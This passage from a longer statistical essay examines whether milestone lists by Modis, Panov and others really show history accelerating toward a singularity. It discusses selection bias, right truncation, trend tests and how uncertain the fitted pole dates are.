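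### Two lists, nearly the same curve

The two lists are independent, which is the best argument for taking these fits seriously. Modis worked in Geneva and Panov in Moscow, and each told Korotayev that he had not known of the other's project. Their bibliographies have no item in common. Modis used only Western sources published in English, while 18 of Panov's 30 references were Russian works and nine were Russian translations.

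The lists also differ. Only the origin of life has roughly the same name and the same date in both. Between 400 million and 150,000 years ago, Modis has ten milestones and Panov has seven, and few of them match. Korotayev objected to much in both lists, including the choice of events and their dates, and began to take them seriously only after each list yielded almost the same equation.

This rules out copying. If one person had arranged the dates to produce a hyperbola, a second person using other sources would probably not have gotten the same exponent. But the agreement on each of the three fitted numbers needs to be considered separately.

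The pole date depends mostly on the last few milestones, which are nearly the same in both lists. Both have a milestone in 1950, under different names, and the next is in 1995 for Modis and 1991 for Panov. People who agree on when the latest turning points happened will get similar poles even if they disagree about the previous four billion years. Korotayev also warns against taking the matching dates too seriously and attributes them largely to coincidence.

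The constant mostly reflects how many events the compiler chose to list. Modis set out to find the 25 most significant milestones, and Panov listed 20. Both lists run from billions of years ago to the 1990s, so their average spacing on a logarithmic scale had to be fairly similar. Korotayev also makes the two curves look closer than they are by rounding both exponents to 1 without refitting the constants. Over four billion years, using an exponent of 1.01 instead of 1 makes a difference of 25%. With the exponent set to 1, the best-fitting constants are about 1.97 and 1.67, so the curves are 18% apart, not 9%.

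The remaining match, the exponent, is the most impressive. An exponent of 1 means that the milestones are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the pole. Both compilers produced this pattern over the whole history of life without trying to fit a hyperbola. The pattern could reflect history itself or a habit that people share when they choose important events. Separate sources do not distinguish these explanations, because people who use different sources can still share the habit.

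### A pole or a turning point

Korotayev interprets the pole in 2029 as an inflection, after which change slows over the long term, and does not expect a singularity then. He thinks the slowdown has probably begun already. Sergey Grinchenko proposed something similar in 2001, with a pole in 1981 followed by deceleration.

The main evidence is world population, which followed the hyperbola published in 1960 until the early 1970s. The growth rate then began to fall, half a century before the hyperbola's pole in late 2026. Korotayev argues that population and milestones belong to one process, in which more people produce more inventions and inventions allow more people to live. Fomin calculated that population grew by a factor of 2.5 to 2.8 between one of Panov's revolutions and the next, and that the intervals shrank by about the same factor. If the rate of revolutions is proportional to population,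 that rate should have stopped following its own hyperbola when population did.

This is a better argument than extending the curve, because it includes a cause and uses data that don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones. But Fomin's match is weaker evidence than it looks, because if population and the rate of revolutions both follow hyperbolas with about the same pole, the two factors must agree whether or not one causes the other. The argument also covers only the human part of the list. The fitted curve doesn't bend, and Panov's list has only one complete interval after 1950, which is too little to show a slowdown. The inflection therefore comes from the comparison with population, not from the milestones.

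Bellina and colleagues also object to comparing milestones with population growth. The hyperbola describes the total number of people in one case and the rate of new milestones in the other, so they argue that the two need different models. Korotayev draws the same distinction in an appendix but still sees a single process. Bellina and colleagues add that growth slows because of outside limits such as scarce resources. Their equations contain no such limits, so they consider the pole date practically unrelated to when a slowdown will begin.

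### Recombination as a cause

Bellina and colleagues propose their recombination model as the mechanism behind the milestones. In the model, each new element multiplies the number of workable combinations by a factor of 1 + α. They estimate this factor at 1.67 for Modis's list and 1.84 for Panov's, and take the similarity as a sign of a common process.

The model shows that a simple cause could produce a hyperbola, but it is little evidence that this cause did. It treats the milestones themselves as the elements being combined, so the Milky Way, flowering plants and the printing press all combine with one another in the same way. The team chose this version because they knew of no specific mechanism behind the milestones, and they estimated α from the same dates it is supposed to explain. The estimate of α also depends on the length of the list. Doubling the number of milestones would reduce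 1 + α to its square root.

Bellina and colleagues got different poles from Korotayev's. They fitted a straight line to the intervals and made it pass through the last complete one, which put the pole in 2058 ± 18 for Modis's list and 2016 ± 3 for Panov's. However, they counted the years in Modis's list back from 2020, while Modis had counted them back from 2000. Correcting this error moves the first pole to about 2038.

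They also ran the model forward one milestone at a time, which gave new milestones in 2045 and 2065. Because 2065 falls after the pole, they concluded that the step-by-step version avoids the singularity. But each interval in this forecast is 66% as long as the one before, so the series still has a pole, now in about 2103.

Three methods applied to Panov's list have produced poles in 2004, 2016 and 2027. These span 23 years, while the poles for the two lists in Korotayev's analysis are two years apart. Bellina and colleagues conclude that the date is almost impossible to estimate reliably.

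| List | Fitted by | Curve | Resulting date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Modis, 28 milestones | Modis | Logistic against event number | Fastest change about 1990 |
| Modis, 28 milestones | Modis | Exponential against event number | Pole by 2026 |
| Modis, 27 milestones | Korotayev | Hyperbola | Pole in 2029 |
| Modis, 27 milestones | Bellina and colleagues | Hyperbola through last interval | Pole in 2058 ± 18 (about 2038 corrected) |
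| Coren, 13 transitions | Modis | Logistic against event number | Fastest change about 1860 |
| Panov, 20 revolutions | Panov | Geometric series | Pole in 2004 |
| Panov, 20 revolutions | Korotayev | Hyperbola | Pole in 2027 |
| Panov, 20 revolutions | Bellina and colleagues | Hyperbola through last interval | Pole in 2016 ± 3 |
| Schmidhuber, 11 past dates | No fit | Halving intervals, end point assumed | Pole about 2040 |
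| Western economic crises | Nottale, Chaline and Grou | Geometric series, ratio 1/1.32 | Pole in 2080 ± 30 |

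## How the choice of events creates acceleration

The hyperbolas Korotayev fitted to the lists of Modis and Panov have exponents very close to 1, so the milestones are spread about evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the pole, the date at which the curve goes to infinity. A list maker can produce this pattern even if history follows no law, by picking about three events from each tenfold span of time, such as 1,000 to 10,000 years before the pole.

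### Even spacing on a logarithmic timeline

The short blog post *Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* (2006) argues that a list of events can't be equally spaced in years if it covers a very long time but also includes recent events so that readers can relate to it. If Modis's 28 milestones were equally spaced over 15.5 billion years, they would be about 570 million years apart, and at most one of them would involve humans.

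A logarithmic timeline solves this problem. Suppose the list maker spaces the events evenly along it. Let one event be *t* years before the present and the next, more recent one *t′* years before the present. Then

log *t* − log *t′* = constant, so *t′*/*t* = *q*, the same fraction every time

The interval between the two events is *t* − *t′*, so

interval = (1 − *q*) × *t*

Each interval is a fixed fraction of the time before the present, so the points form a straight line with a slope of 1 on a log-log plot, whatever the true rate of events was.

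The blogger checked this against Modis's data by fitting a straight line to the intervals on linear axes, and got an R-squared of 0.7. This is a weak test because a few of the oldest events determine the fit. *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* (Modis, 2024) lists 28 dates, which give an R-squared of 0.93. Removing only the Big Bang raises it to 0.99.

The version of the list that Korotayev analysed leaves out the Big Bang and has 26 intervals. On average, an interval lasts just over half of the time between its start and the year 2000, and the fraction ranges from 34% to 90%. The length of an interval is therefore roughly proportional to the time between its start and 2000 at every scale, from billions of years to decades.

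### An R-squared of 0.97 from random events

Perfectly even spacing gives an R-squared of 1, but since no one spaces events perfectly, the log-uniform null is a more useful baseline. It assumes that the listed events are scattered evenly along a logarithmic scale of time before the present, with no law of acceleration. In the simplest version, the events fall at random, with an average of one for every factor of *e* (about 2.72) in age.

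Take an event *t* years ago. On the logarithmic scale, the distance to the next event follows an exponential distribution with an average of 1. Converted back to years, this puts the next event at some fraction of *t* years ago, and every fraction between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The interval is what remains of *t*, so it too is an equally likely fraction:

interval = *U* × *t*, where *U* is a random number between 0 and 1

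Taking natural logarithms,

ln(interval) = ln *t* + ln *U*

This is a line with a slope of 1, plus scatter. From 10 billion years ago to 5 years ago, ln *t* covers 21.4 units, and the variance of an even spread is its width squared divided by 12, or 38.2. The variance of ln *U* is exactly 1. Since R-squared is the variance due to the line divided by the total variance,

R² = 38.2 / (38.2 + 1) = 0.97

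A single random list would have about 21 events, and its R-squared would usually fall between 0.94 and 0.99. R-squared is high because the dates span a wide range, and the number of events makes little difference. With very many events, the scatter variance rises only to about 1.6 and R-squared falls only to 0.96.

The lists of Modis and Panov fit better than this, with an R-squared of about 0.999. Most of the scatter in a random list comes from pairs of events that happen to fall close together. If *U* is 0.01, for example, the interval is far below the line. List makers avoid such pairs. Someone who has just listed the first orangutans is unlikely to add another ape from a few thousand years later, and someone who notices a long gap will look for an event to put in it. Both habits make the spacing more even, which moves R-squared closer to 1.

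To put a number on this, divide the same scale into 27 equal buckets and choose one event at random from each.

| How events fall on the logarithmic scale | Variance of the scatter | R-squared |
| --- | --- | --- |
| At random, one per factor of *e* on average | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| One at a random place in each of 27 equal buckets | 0.17 | 0.996 |
| Modis's actual dates, with 2000 as the present | 0.05 | 0.999 |
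| Perfectly evenly spaced | 0 | 1 |

Random scatter alone therefore does not adequately explain Modis's list. In a random list, about a third of the intervals would last less than 34% of the time from their start to the present. None of Modis's 26 intervals is that short, which would happen in fewer than one in 40,000 random lists. The events are very evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale, either because history unfolded that way or because of how they were chosen.

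### Modis's buckets

Modis's method produced at least part of the acceleration. Modis tried time buckets of several sizes on the 302 source dates before settling on widening ones, and set their widths so that each bucket contained one cluster and therefore produced one milestone.

If every bucket contributes one milestone, and the buckets widen in proportion to their age, the milestones must be fairly evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale. The second row of the table shows this effect on dates with no pattern. Using the peak of a cluster, which tends to be nearer the middle of the bucket than a random date, would raise R-squared further. Some clusters do reflect several sources naming the same event, such as the extinction of the dinosaurs. But the procedure would have produced a nearly straight line from almost any large collection of dates that covered the whole scale.

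Sagan's Cosmic Calendar, the largest of the thirteen sources, shows how much the apparent acceleration depends on the choice of timeline. One day on the calendar stands for about 41 million years, and one second for about 475 years. Sagan lists 15 entries between 620 million and 41 million years ago, on average 41 million years apart, and 11 entries in the last 4,800 years, on average 480 years apart. These two runs make up more than half of the list, and there is no acceleration within either. The entries get closer together only between the two runs, as Sagan moves from days to seconds.

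Modis criticized this, saying that Sagan seemed to follow the structure of the time buckets instead of the spacing of the events. The criticism is fair, but it applies equally to buckets that widen logarithmically. In the period where Sagan lists 15 evenly spaced entries, the canonical list has four milestones.

The twentieth-century milestones came largely from Modis's own list. Without those of 1950 and 1995, the shortest interval would be 125 years instead of 45, so any estimate of the singularity's date depends mainly on his choice of recent milestones.

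Panov's list is just as regular, and Korotayev doesn't describe any bucketing behind it. If selection also explains this list, it must have worked through habit rather than an explicit procedure. Habit is harder to demonstrate, but the dates show signs of it.

### Merging old events and splitting recent ones

*Special Present fallacy explains accelerating paradigms shifts* argues that someone living in 1600 would have listed as many earth-shattering events for the previous century as people today list for the twentieth. People today reduce all of those earlier events to a single entry, "the Reformation", but list radio, television, powered flight, nuclear weapons, transistors and the Internet separately.

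This habit can make a constant rate look like steady acceleration. Suppose important events have occurred every 25 years for the last 800 years, making 32 in all. A list maker keeps one from the last 25 years, one from the 25 years before that, and one each from the periods 50 to 100, 100 to 200, 200 to 400 and 400 to 800 years ago. If each listed event falls in the middle of its period, the intervals between them are 300, 150, 75, 37.5 and 25 years. The first four intervals halve at each step, even though the events occurred at a constant rate.

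The events on Panov's list vary greatly in length. He dates the Cambrian explosion to between 590 and 510 million years ago, and the second industrial revolution to between 1830 and 1840. The 80 million years he gives the Cambrian explosion are longer than the whole period since the dinosaurs died out, which contains 16 of his 20 revolutions. Two events can't be listed a million years apart if each is defined as something that takes tens of millions of years.

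A historian may have good reason to merge many events into one, as with the Reformation. Modis merges recent events too, putting DNA, the transistor, nuclear energy and the Second World War into a single milestone. Merging becomes a problem when how much is merged depends on the events' age, because the intervals then partly measure how finely the list maker divided each period.

Milestone lists also narrow their subject as they approach the present. Modis's list begins with the whole universe, moves to the Earth and then to life, and then follows one line of descent through primates, apes and early humans to literate civilisations, dropping the branches that lead to other species. A list that followed the ancestors of whales would also have ever finer divisions as it approached the modern species. Modis acknowledges in the 2024 article that the analysis takes a human point of view and ignores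 how complexity developed elsewhere in the universe, but argues that in a sense this is the only view that counts. That view may be a reasonable way to choose what to study, but it is a poor basis for calculating a rate, because the set of possible events changes as the subject narrows.

Sergey Tsirel argues that geological evolution doesn't belong in the same series as biological and social change, because its relationship with biological evolution is complicated and has no definite direction (Цирель, 2020, *Big History и Singularity как метафоры, гипотезы и прогноз* ["Big History and the Singularity as Metaphors, Hypotheses and a Forecast"]).

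Modis's partial reply is that leaving out the Big Bang and the formation of galaxies hardly changes the fitted curves, and that leaving out everything before humans wouldn't change them much. But the same would be true under the log-uniform null. Events scattered evenly on a logarithmic scale have the same pattern in every part of the scale, so removing the oldest ones doesn't change the slope. The reply shows that the early milestones aren't responsible for the trend, but not whether the trend comes from history or from how the events were selected.

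### Choosing the story first

In *Postscript Re*, the musician and computer scientist Jaron Lanier (2001) asked more bluntly whether Kurzweil, who by then was showing audiences a "countdown" to the singularity, was "stacking the deck" by choosing points to fit the curves he wanted. Lanier pointed out that a pessimist could list Sputnik, the Apollo missions, the space shuttle and a run of failed Mars missions, and conclude that space exploration was in permanent decline. He thought this extrapolation was meaningless too, but saw no essential difference between it and Kurzweil's method.

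Lanier's other example is more uncomfortable, because the events were important and the acceleration felt real at the time. It lists 1776, the American Civil War, women's suffrage, the civil rights struggle, the anti-war movement, women's liberation, gay rights and animal rights. If the Civil War is dated to 1861, women's suffrage to 1920 and the civil rights struggle to 1955, the first three intervals are 85, 59 and 35 years, and the later ones are much shorter. Lanier, who was nine in 1969, recalls that social change then seemed about to reach a singularity, and that people were depressed when it didn't.

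These examples show that someone who wants an accelerating list of events can find one, but not that Modis or Panov did this. Modis took some trouble to avoid it by using other people's dates. Lanier also accepts that many of the trends were genuine. He argues that they ran into limits or that other processes overtook them, which is an objection to extending the trends rather than to the dates behind them.

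### Memory

This bias can be unintentional. Schmidhuber suggests that people's memories and societies' history books may give equal space to successive periods of the past, each twice as long as the one that came after it. Events from two to four lifetimes ago would then get about as much space as events from four to eight lifetimes ago. If the number of events listed from each period is proportional to its space, the events will be spread evenly on a logarithmic scale of time before the present. They would then seem to accelerate toward the present, no matter when the person remembering them lived.

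Schmidhuber briefly proposes a second rule, which he calls similar, in which all the events older than *n* years together get space proportional to 1/*n*. Under this rule, however, the intervals between events grow with the square of their age, so the log-log line has a slope of 2. The slopes for Modis's and Panov's lists are close to 1, which matches only the first rule.

Schmidhuber offers all this as a question about his own list, which ends in 2040, and doesn't test it. He points out that all of Kurzweil's historians are contemporary, and that a historian of 1525 would have included events that seemed important then but that most people have since forgotten. Chronicles from that period survive, so someone could check. If milestones follow a hyperbola with a pole in 2029, Korotayev's equation gives a typical interval of about 250 years around 1500. A chronicler at that date who listed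 only events of that rank should have found at most one in the previous two centuries. If memory is responsible for the apparent acceleration, the chronicler would have found several, closer together toward 1500.

### Missing records and unfinished waits

Some apparent acceleration arises because less evidence survives from older periods. Older fossils are rarer, older documents have had longer to burn or rot, and older events are dated less precisely. Even a list of every recorded event would therefore contain more from recent centuries. Seismologists have a similar problem, because newer instruments detect earthquakes that older ones missed. It is unclear how much this affects the milestone lists. They contain only very large events, which are less likely to have vanished completely, but poor dating makes it easier to merge neighbouring events.

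A different problem affects lists of how long things took. A list that includes only completed waits omits the long ones that began recently, because they have not ended yet, so recent waits look short. Statisticians call this right truncation.

Suppose that four new technologies appear in each of the years 1960, 1970, 1980 and 1990, and that the four need 10, 20, 30 and 40 years to reach mass use. The mix of adoption times is then the same in every decade. A forecaster in 2000 collects all the technologies that have reached mass use by then.

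| Year introduced | Completed adoption times (years) | Average (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1960 | 10, 20, 30, 40 | 25 |
| 1970 | 10, 20, 30 | 20 |
| 1980 | 10, 20 | 15 |
| 1990 | 10 | 10 |

The averages fall in a straight line that reaches zero in 2010. A quarter of new technologies still take 40 years to spread, but the forecaster would conclude that new technologies will soon spread instantly.

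Kurzweil's chart of adoption times is open to this bias, and so is any chart of the time taken to solve AI benchmarks that omits the unsolved ones. The bias is strongest for the most recent entries and can't by itself explain differences among technologies introduced a century ago. The simplest remedy is to track every technology for the same length of time after its introduction. In the table, one in four technologies from each year reaches mass use within ten years, so the trend disappears. This remedy also requires counting the technologies that never caught on.

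Right truncation affects an event sequence less than it affects a list of adoption times, because each interval ends when the next begins, so only the current one is unfinished. But the current interval is the most relevant to a forecast, and leaving it out hides a slowdown until the next event occurs.

### Testing the reply that independent lists agree

Korotayev's main defence of the milestone fits is that two independent lists gave nearly the same curve. If each compiler had made random mistakes or followed personal whims, the agreement would be surprising.

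Korotayev's fitted exponents are 1.003 and 1.01. This result is much less surprising if both compilers spread their events evenly on a logarithmic scale, because that spacing would give an exponent of about 1. Even if about 20 events were placed at random on that scale, with zero set at the present, the fitted exponent would usually be within 0.07 of 1, a range that easily includes both of Korotayev's values.

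The null also predicts the constant in each equation from only the first date, the last date, the pole and the number of events. Modis's 27 milestones run from 10 billion years to 34 years before the pole in 2029. Dividing that range into 26 equal steps on a logarithmic scale makes each interval 53% of the time left until the pole, so the constant is 1/0.53, or about 1.90. The same calculation for Panov's 20 revolutions gives 1.61. With the exponent set to 1, fitting all the dates gives constants of about 1.97 and 1.67, so both predictions are within 4%.

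Both men compiled their lists within a few years of 2000 and wanted to continue them to the present. This could explain why their poles are close together, even though one used Russian sources and the other used English ones.

Modis similarly says that the thirteen sources behind the canonical list "corroborate each other". Some of that agreement comes from how he prepared the data. He scaled the lists so that they all gave the same total complexity over the same period, which removes differences in how many events each compiler included. Most of the compilers also weren't trying to rank events by importance. According to Modis, only he and Boyer directly answered the question of which 25 milestones mattered most. He says others, such as Sagan and the museum, wanted to put events into perspective in time, which is most convenient to do on a logarithmic timeline.

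The acceleration could still be real. The blogger behind the Special Present argument had earlier proposed that population growth caused it over the last two thousand years, with every billion people producing roughly two breakthroughs per century. At that rate, one billion people would produce a breakthrough every 50 years, and six billion would produce one about every eight years. The blogger suspected that population explained most of the trend in historical times and selection explained some of it, but didn't try to separate them and doubted that such sparse data were worth the effort.

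### Fixed rules and complete registers

Separating them requires a list of events that nobody chose with the timeline in mind. One way is to fix the selection rule in advance and apply the same threshold to old and recent events. For extinctions, a researcher could count every case in which more than a given percentage of genera disappeared within a given time. The rule must also define how close together two events have to be to count as one, and that gap must be the same number of years throughout, or the merging problem returns.

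A rule like this is possible for extinctions because they have a common unit. It is hard to imagine a rule that would cover the Milky Way, flowering plants and the transistor. Better rules can therefore fix a narrower series, but probably not one that runs from the Big Bang to the Internet.

Another way to limit the effect of choosing events is to use a complete register. The record of interstate wars that Clauset analysed includes every war that meets a fixed definition, and it shows no clear acceleration or slowdown. Patent offices register inventions without a historian later deciding which ones mattered. Bellina and colleagues date the exponential growth of US patents from about 1860. This growth is real acceleration, but its rate never becomes infinite at a finite date, whereas the milestone lists imply a rate that does. The comparison is only suggestive, because most patents cover minor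 inventions and the number of applications depends on law and business as well as ingenuity.

Even a complete count can give an unstable forecast. World population figures don't depend on anyone's choice of milestones, yet the fitted date of the singularity has changed with the last observation. Bellina and colleagues repeat an example from the 1960 paper on world population. With data up to the year 800, Charlemagne would have predicted a singularity 300 years ahead. Napoleon, with a thousand more years of data, would have predicted one about 30 years ahead.

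## Testing a short list of dates for acceleration

Even a fairly chosen list can be too short to support a forecast. Before announcing a date, a forecaster should check whether the rate of events is rising, which curve describes the rise, and how precisely the data determine the pole date. Finally, the forecaster should repeat the analysis using only the data available at earlier dates and see whether those forecasts held up.

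### Is the rate rising?

Engineers face the same problem with machines that break down, get repaired and break down again. If the failures come closer together, the machine is wearing out. Engineers often use the Laplace test to detect this. It relies on the fact that, given the number of events a constant-rate Poisson process produces in a period, each event is equally likely to fall anywhere in that period. The average of the event times should therefore be near the middle. If the rate is rising, the events tend to fall later in the period.

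For *n* events in a period of length *τ*, the test statistic is

*W* = (sum of the event times − *nτ*/2) / (*τ*√(*n*/12))

The numerator is the events' total distance past the midpoint, and the denominator is the typical size of that total under chance alone. If events occur at a constant rate, *W* falls outside ±1.96 about 5% of the time. *TTT-based tests for trend in repairable systems data* (Kvaløy and Lindqvist, 1998) gives a rule of thumb that three events are enough for this approximation.

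Take the earlier example of events in years 0, 16, 24, 28 and 30, with gaps of 16, 8, 4 and 2 years. The record starts at the first event and stops at the last. The last event falls at the end of the period by definition, so it carries no information about where events tend to fall. The version of the test for this case, given by Lindqvist (2014), in *TMA4275 Lifetime Analysis*, leaves it out:

*W* = (16 + 24 + 28 − 3 × 15) / (30 × √(3/12)) = 23/15 = 1.53

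This is below both 1.96 and the 1.64 needed in a one-sided test, which looks only for acceleration. The exact chance of a result at least this strong at a constant rate is 6.6%. So four gaps that halve perfectly aren't quite enough to reject a constant rate. A fifth gap of one year would raise *W* to 2.01.

The stopping rule matters a lot with so few events. A forecaster who forgot to leave out the last event would get a *W* of 2.19 and report a significant trend. If the forecaster kept watching until year 40 and nothing more happened, all four later events would count over a 40-year period, and *W* would fall to 0.78. The test accounts for the time since the last event, which a chart of completed intervals leaves out.

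Four random gaps have a 1 in 24 chance, or 4.2%, of each being shorter than the last, just under the usual 5% threshold. A forecaster who tries both tests and reports the better result has a false-alarm rate above 5%, so it is best to choose the test before looking at the gaps.

Kvaløy and Lindqvist describe two common models of a changing rate. One is the log-linear rate, also known as the Cox–Lewis model:

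rate = exp(*a* + *bt*)

This is exponential growth in calendar time, with a doubling time of 0.693/*b*. The Laplace test is the most powerful test for detecting it. For the three inner events of the example, the best-fitting doubling time is 5.6 years.

The other is the power-law process:

rate = *αβt*^(*β* − 1)

Here *t* is the time since observation began, and *β* above 1 means acceleration. The best test of a constant rate against an increasing power law is the Military Handbook test, which doubles the sum of the logarithms of *τ*/*t* for the events. Lindqvist points out that at a constant rate the result follows a chi-squared distribution exactly, with two degrees of freedom per event. The example gives 1.84 on six degrees of freedom. Small values indicate acceleration, and the 5% threshold is 1.64, so this test also narrowly fails to reject a constant rate. The same distribution gives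 a 95% range for *β* of 0.7 to 7.8, so the four gaps are compatible with anything from a slight slowdown to a rate that rises as almost the seventh power of time.

Neither model has a pole. The power-law process is easy to confuse with a hyperbola, but it measures time forward from the start of the record rather than backward from *T\**. A significant result on either test is evidence that events are speeding up, but not specifically that they are approaching a singularity.

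These tests also assume that events occur independently, and Kvaløy and Lindqvist warn that they can be strongly misleading when this is false. In one of their simulations, five systems each had a constant event rate, but the rates differed and the observation periods only partly overlapped. Tests that pooled the five as if they were identical reported a trend more than 10% of the time instead of 5%. A milestone list that moves from geology to primates to computers similarly pools different processes. Kvaløy and Lindqvist also repeat a warning that a real trend may be one part of a slow oscillation, and note that the choice of time scale affects the result. For example, a car's failures form different patterns when plotted against calendar time, mileage and cumulative repair cost.

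Whether a list of milestones shows acceleration can depend heavily on the time scale. *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) lists 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire, 700,000 years before 2000, to artificial intelligence, dated to 2023. In calendar time, the Laplace statistic for this list is 5.3, close to the maximum of 6 for a list of this length. That rules out a constant rate, but no one who compiles such a list expects events to be evenly spaced over 700,000 years. On a logarithmic scale of time before 2026, where events would be evenly spaced under the log-uniform null, the statistic is −0.4, which gives no sign of acceleration beyond what that null would produce.

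### Which curve fits best?

Suppose the list does pass a trend test. The forecaster then has to choose between curves with a pole and curves without one, and the usual way is to compare their likelihoods. The likelihood of a curve is the probability (or probability density) of the observed data if that curve were correct. A curve with more adjustable constants can always follow the data at least as closely as a simpler version of itself, so statisticians add a penalty for each constant. Two common scores are

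AIC = 2*p* − 2 ln *L*
BIC = *p* ln *n* − 2 ln *L*

where *L* is the likelihood, *p* the number of fitted constants and *n* the number of observations. Lower scores are better. For lists of eight or more observations, BIC has the heavier penalty.

For the three inner events of the example, this method makes an exponential rate 1.4 times as likely as the best hyperbola, even though the gaps are an exact geometric series with a pole at year 32. Each curve has one constant that controls its shape, so the penalties cancel, and a ratio of 1.4 is far too small to choose between the curves. The exponential comes out ahead because a Poisson model treats the gaps as random and gives no weight to the fact that each is exactly half of the one before. Regression on the logarithms of the gaps instead treats any regularity as real, and fits the geometric series with no error.

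More events make it easier to distinguish exponential acceleration from acceleration toward a pole, but accuracy improves slowly. In *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011) simulated 500 event sequences of each kind, fitted both models to every sequence and chose the model with the lower BIC. They chose correctly 70% of the time with 20 events per sequence, 90% with 100 and 99% with 1,000. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. The milestone lists have between 13 and 28 events.

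Those success rates are also optimistic because Bell and colleagues gave the fitting program the date of the pole, which a forecaster has to estimate. Most of the difference between the curves appears just before the pole. When Bell and colleagues cut one of the simulated sequences off 20 days early and treated that as the failure date, the exponential became 1.6 times as likely as the true model, even though the evidence for the true model had been overwhelming on the complete sequence.

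Modis made this kind of comparison in 2002 with the list of 28 milestones. The exponential against milestone number, which implies a pole, had a chi-squared of 28.3 on 25 degrees of freedom. The logistic, which implies that change has peaked, had a chi-squared of 20.2 on 24. Chi-squared is calculated by dividing each error by its error bar, squaring the results and adding them up. The degrees of freedom are the number of points minus the number of fitted constants. Both values are ordinary for their degrees of freedom, so neither curve is a bad fit by itself.

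Comparing the exponential and the logistic directly is more informative. The logistic reduces chi-squared by 8.1 with one extra constant. If the exponential were correct, a reduction that large would occur roughly 0.4% of the time. The logistic is about 21 times as well supported as the exponential by AIC, and about 11 times by BIC. Taken at face value, this is decent evidence against a pole.

The result depends on the most recent milestones, whose error bars Modis set arbitrarily. Both fitted curves give about 61 years for the second-to-last interval, which is 50 years in the list. They differ only at the last interval, where the logistic gives 42 years, much closer to the actual 45 than the exponential's 29. Doubling a point's error bar cuts its contribution to chi-squared to a quarter. The dates matter too. If Modis had dated the Internet to 1985 instead of 1995, the last interval would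 have been 35 years, about the geometric mean of the two curves' values. Modis did the comparison properly, but its inputs are too uncertain to support odds of 20 to 1.

Modis returned to the logistic in 2026 with the shorter list and reported an R-squared of 0.980 between the fitted and observed values of added complexity. This is limited evidence of a good fit, because the score depends almost entirely on four recent intervals and the curve has three adjustable constants. Added complexity is one divided by the interval that follows, and nine of the thirteen values are less than a tenth of the largest, so they have little effect on an R-squared calculated on a linear scale.

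R-squared is a poor way to choose between S-shaped curves, even with good data. In *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, Spiess and Neumeyer (2010) generated 26 points from a known S-curve, added random noise and fitted nine different S-curves. They did this 2,000 times at each of six noise levels. At a medium noise level, R-squared adjusted for the number of constants selected the true curve 48% of the time, while BIC and a version of AIC corrected for small samples both selected it more than 80% of the time. Even at the highest noise level, all nine curves had an average R-squared above 0.99, so the averages for the true and wrong curves differed only in the later decimal places.

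### How uncertain is the pole date?

If the forecaster settles on a geometric series, the time left until the pole is the next interval divided by 1 − *r*. With a next interval of 10 years, the result depends heavily on the interval ratio:

| Interval ratio (*r*) | Years until the pole | Range if *r* is uncertain by 0.05 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 17 | 15–18 |
| 0.6 | 25 | 22–29 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40–67 |
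| 0.9 | 100 | 67–200 |

An error of 0.05 in *r* has little effect on the wait when the intervals shrink quickly, but it can double the wait when they shrink slowly. The next interval is also an estimate, and an error in it changes the wait by the same percentage.

Profile likelihood is a good way to combine these uncertainties. Maiwald, Hass and colleagues (2016), in *Driving the Model to Its Limit*, describe the method for models of chemical reactions in cells, but it works for any fitted curve. The forecaster fixes the pole at some date, adjusts every other constant to get the best possible fit, and writes down the likelihood. Then the forecaster moves the pole and does it again. The 95% range consists of all the dates for which twice the drop in log-likelihood, compared with the best date, is no more than 3.84. (Short lists need a higher threshold when the size of the scatter is also an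 estimate.)

The least-squares line for Hawkins's five mindsteps, for example, has its pole in about 2032. But the line has two constants fitted to only four intervals, which leaves very little information about the scatter. Adjusting the threshold for this gives a 95% range for the pole from about 1933 to about AD 4300. That range includes Hawkins's forecast of 2053 and nearly any other date someone might propose.

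The range can also have no upper end. Suppose the events of the example follow a Poisson process with a hyperbolic rate, *k*/(*T\** − *t*). Given the end of the record at year 30, each inner event at time *t* contributes

1 / [(*T\** − *t*) × ln(*T\**/(*T\** − 30))]

to the likelihood. Multiplying the three contributions for different values of *T\** gives this profile:

| Pole date tried | Twice the drop in log-likelihood |
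| --- | --- |
| Year 32 | 0.07 |
| Year 33.3 (best) | 0 |
| Year 40 | 0.31 |
| Year 100 | 1.37 |
| Never | 1.88 |

The best-fitting date is year 33.3, but no later date, however distant, reaches the cutoff of 3.84. As *T\** moves later, the hyperbola flattens toward a constant rate, which the Laplace test could not rule out for these data. The 95% range therefore starts just after year 30 and has no upper limit.

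Maiwald and colleagues call a constant like this practically non-identifiable. They point out that an ordinary "plus or minus" error bar is always finite, so it can't represent a range with no limit. A profile that flattens out in one direction also indicates which simpler model would fit just as well, which in the example is a constant rate. If the forecaster also lets the exponent of the hyperbola vary, the fit keeps improving as the pole moves later, and the curve approaches exponential growth. A computer search for the best pole will therefore often return the latest date it was allowed to try.

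A profile can also have more than one peak. Filimonov, Demos and Sornette (2016), in *Modified Profile Likelihood Inference and Interval Forecast*, fitted a model of stock-market bubbles to the Shanghai Composite index. The model has a critical date, when the bubble should end, and six other constants that set the shape of the price curve. Using 180 days of prices up to 12 June 2015, the day the market peaked, they found a best critical date of 8 July and a second candidate of 18 June. The first was only 1.56 times as likely as the second, and the range of acceptable dates was very broad. They concluded that relying on a single best date can be quite misleading. They also warn that the ordinary profile may be too narrow, because it treats the other constants at each date as if they were known exactly. Their modified profile corrects for this.

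Some uncertainty remains even when the forecaster has the right curve and plenty of data. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) tested forecasts on simulated 500-day earthquake sequences that followed a known law with a pole, so the only source of error was chance. At 25 days before the eruption, 10% of forecasts were more than 8 days early or late. If the forecaster also had to estimate the exponent, 10% were more than 18 days out. Maximum likelihood did better in these trials than the methods then in use, which added biases. No one has a comparable law for history, so forecasts from milestones should do considerably worse.

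### When R-squared measures the method

Many milestone forecasts report a high R-squared instead of a range for the pole. Besides the problems that affect any R-squared, two features of these charts can raise the value.

Both axes of the log-log chart come from the same dates. Each interval is plotted against a length of time that includes it, so the points will usually fall close to a straight line.

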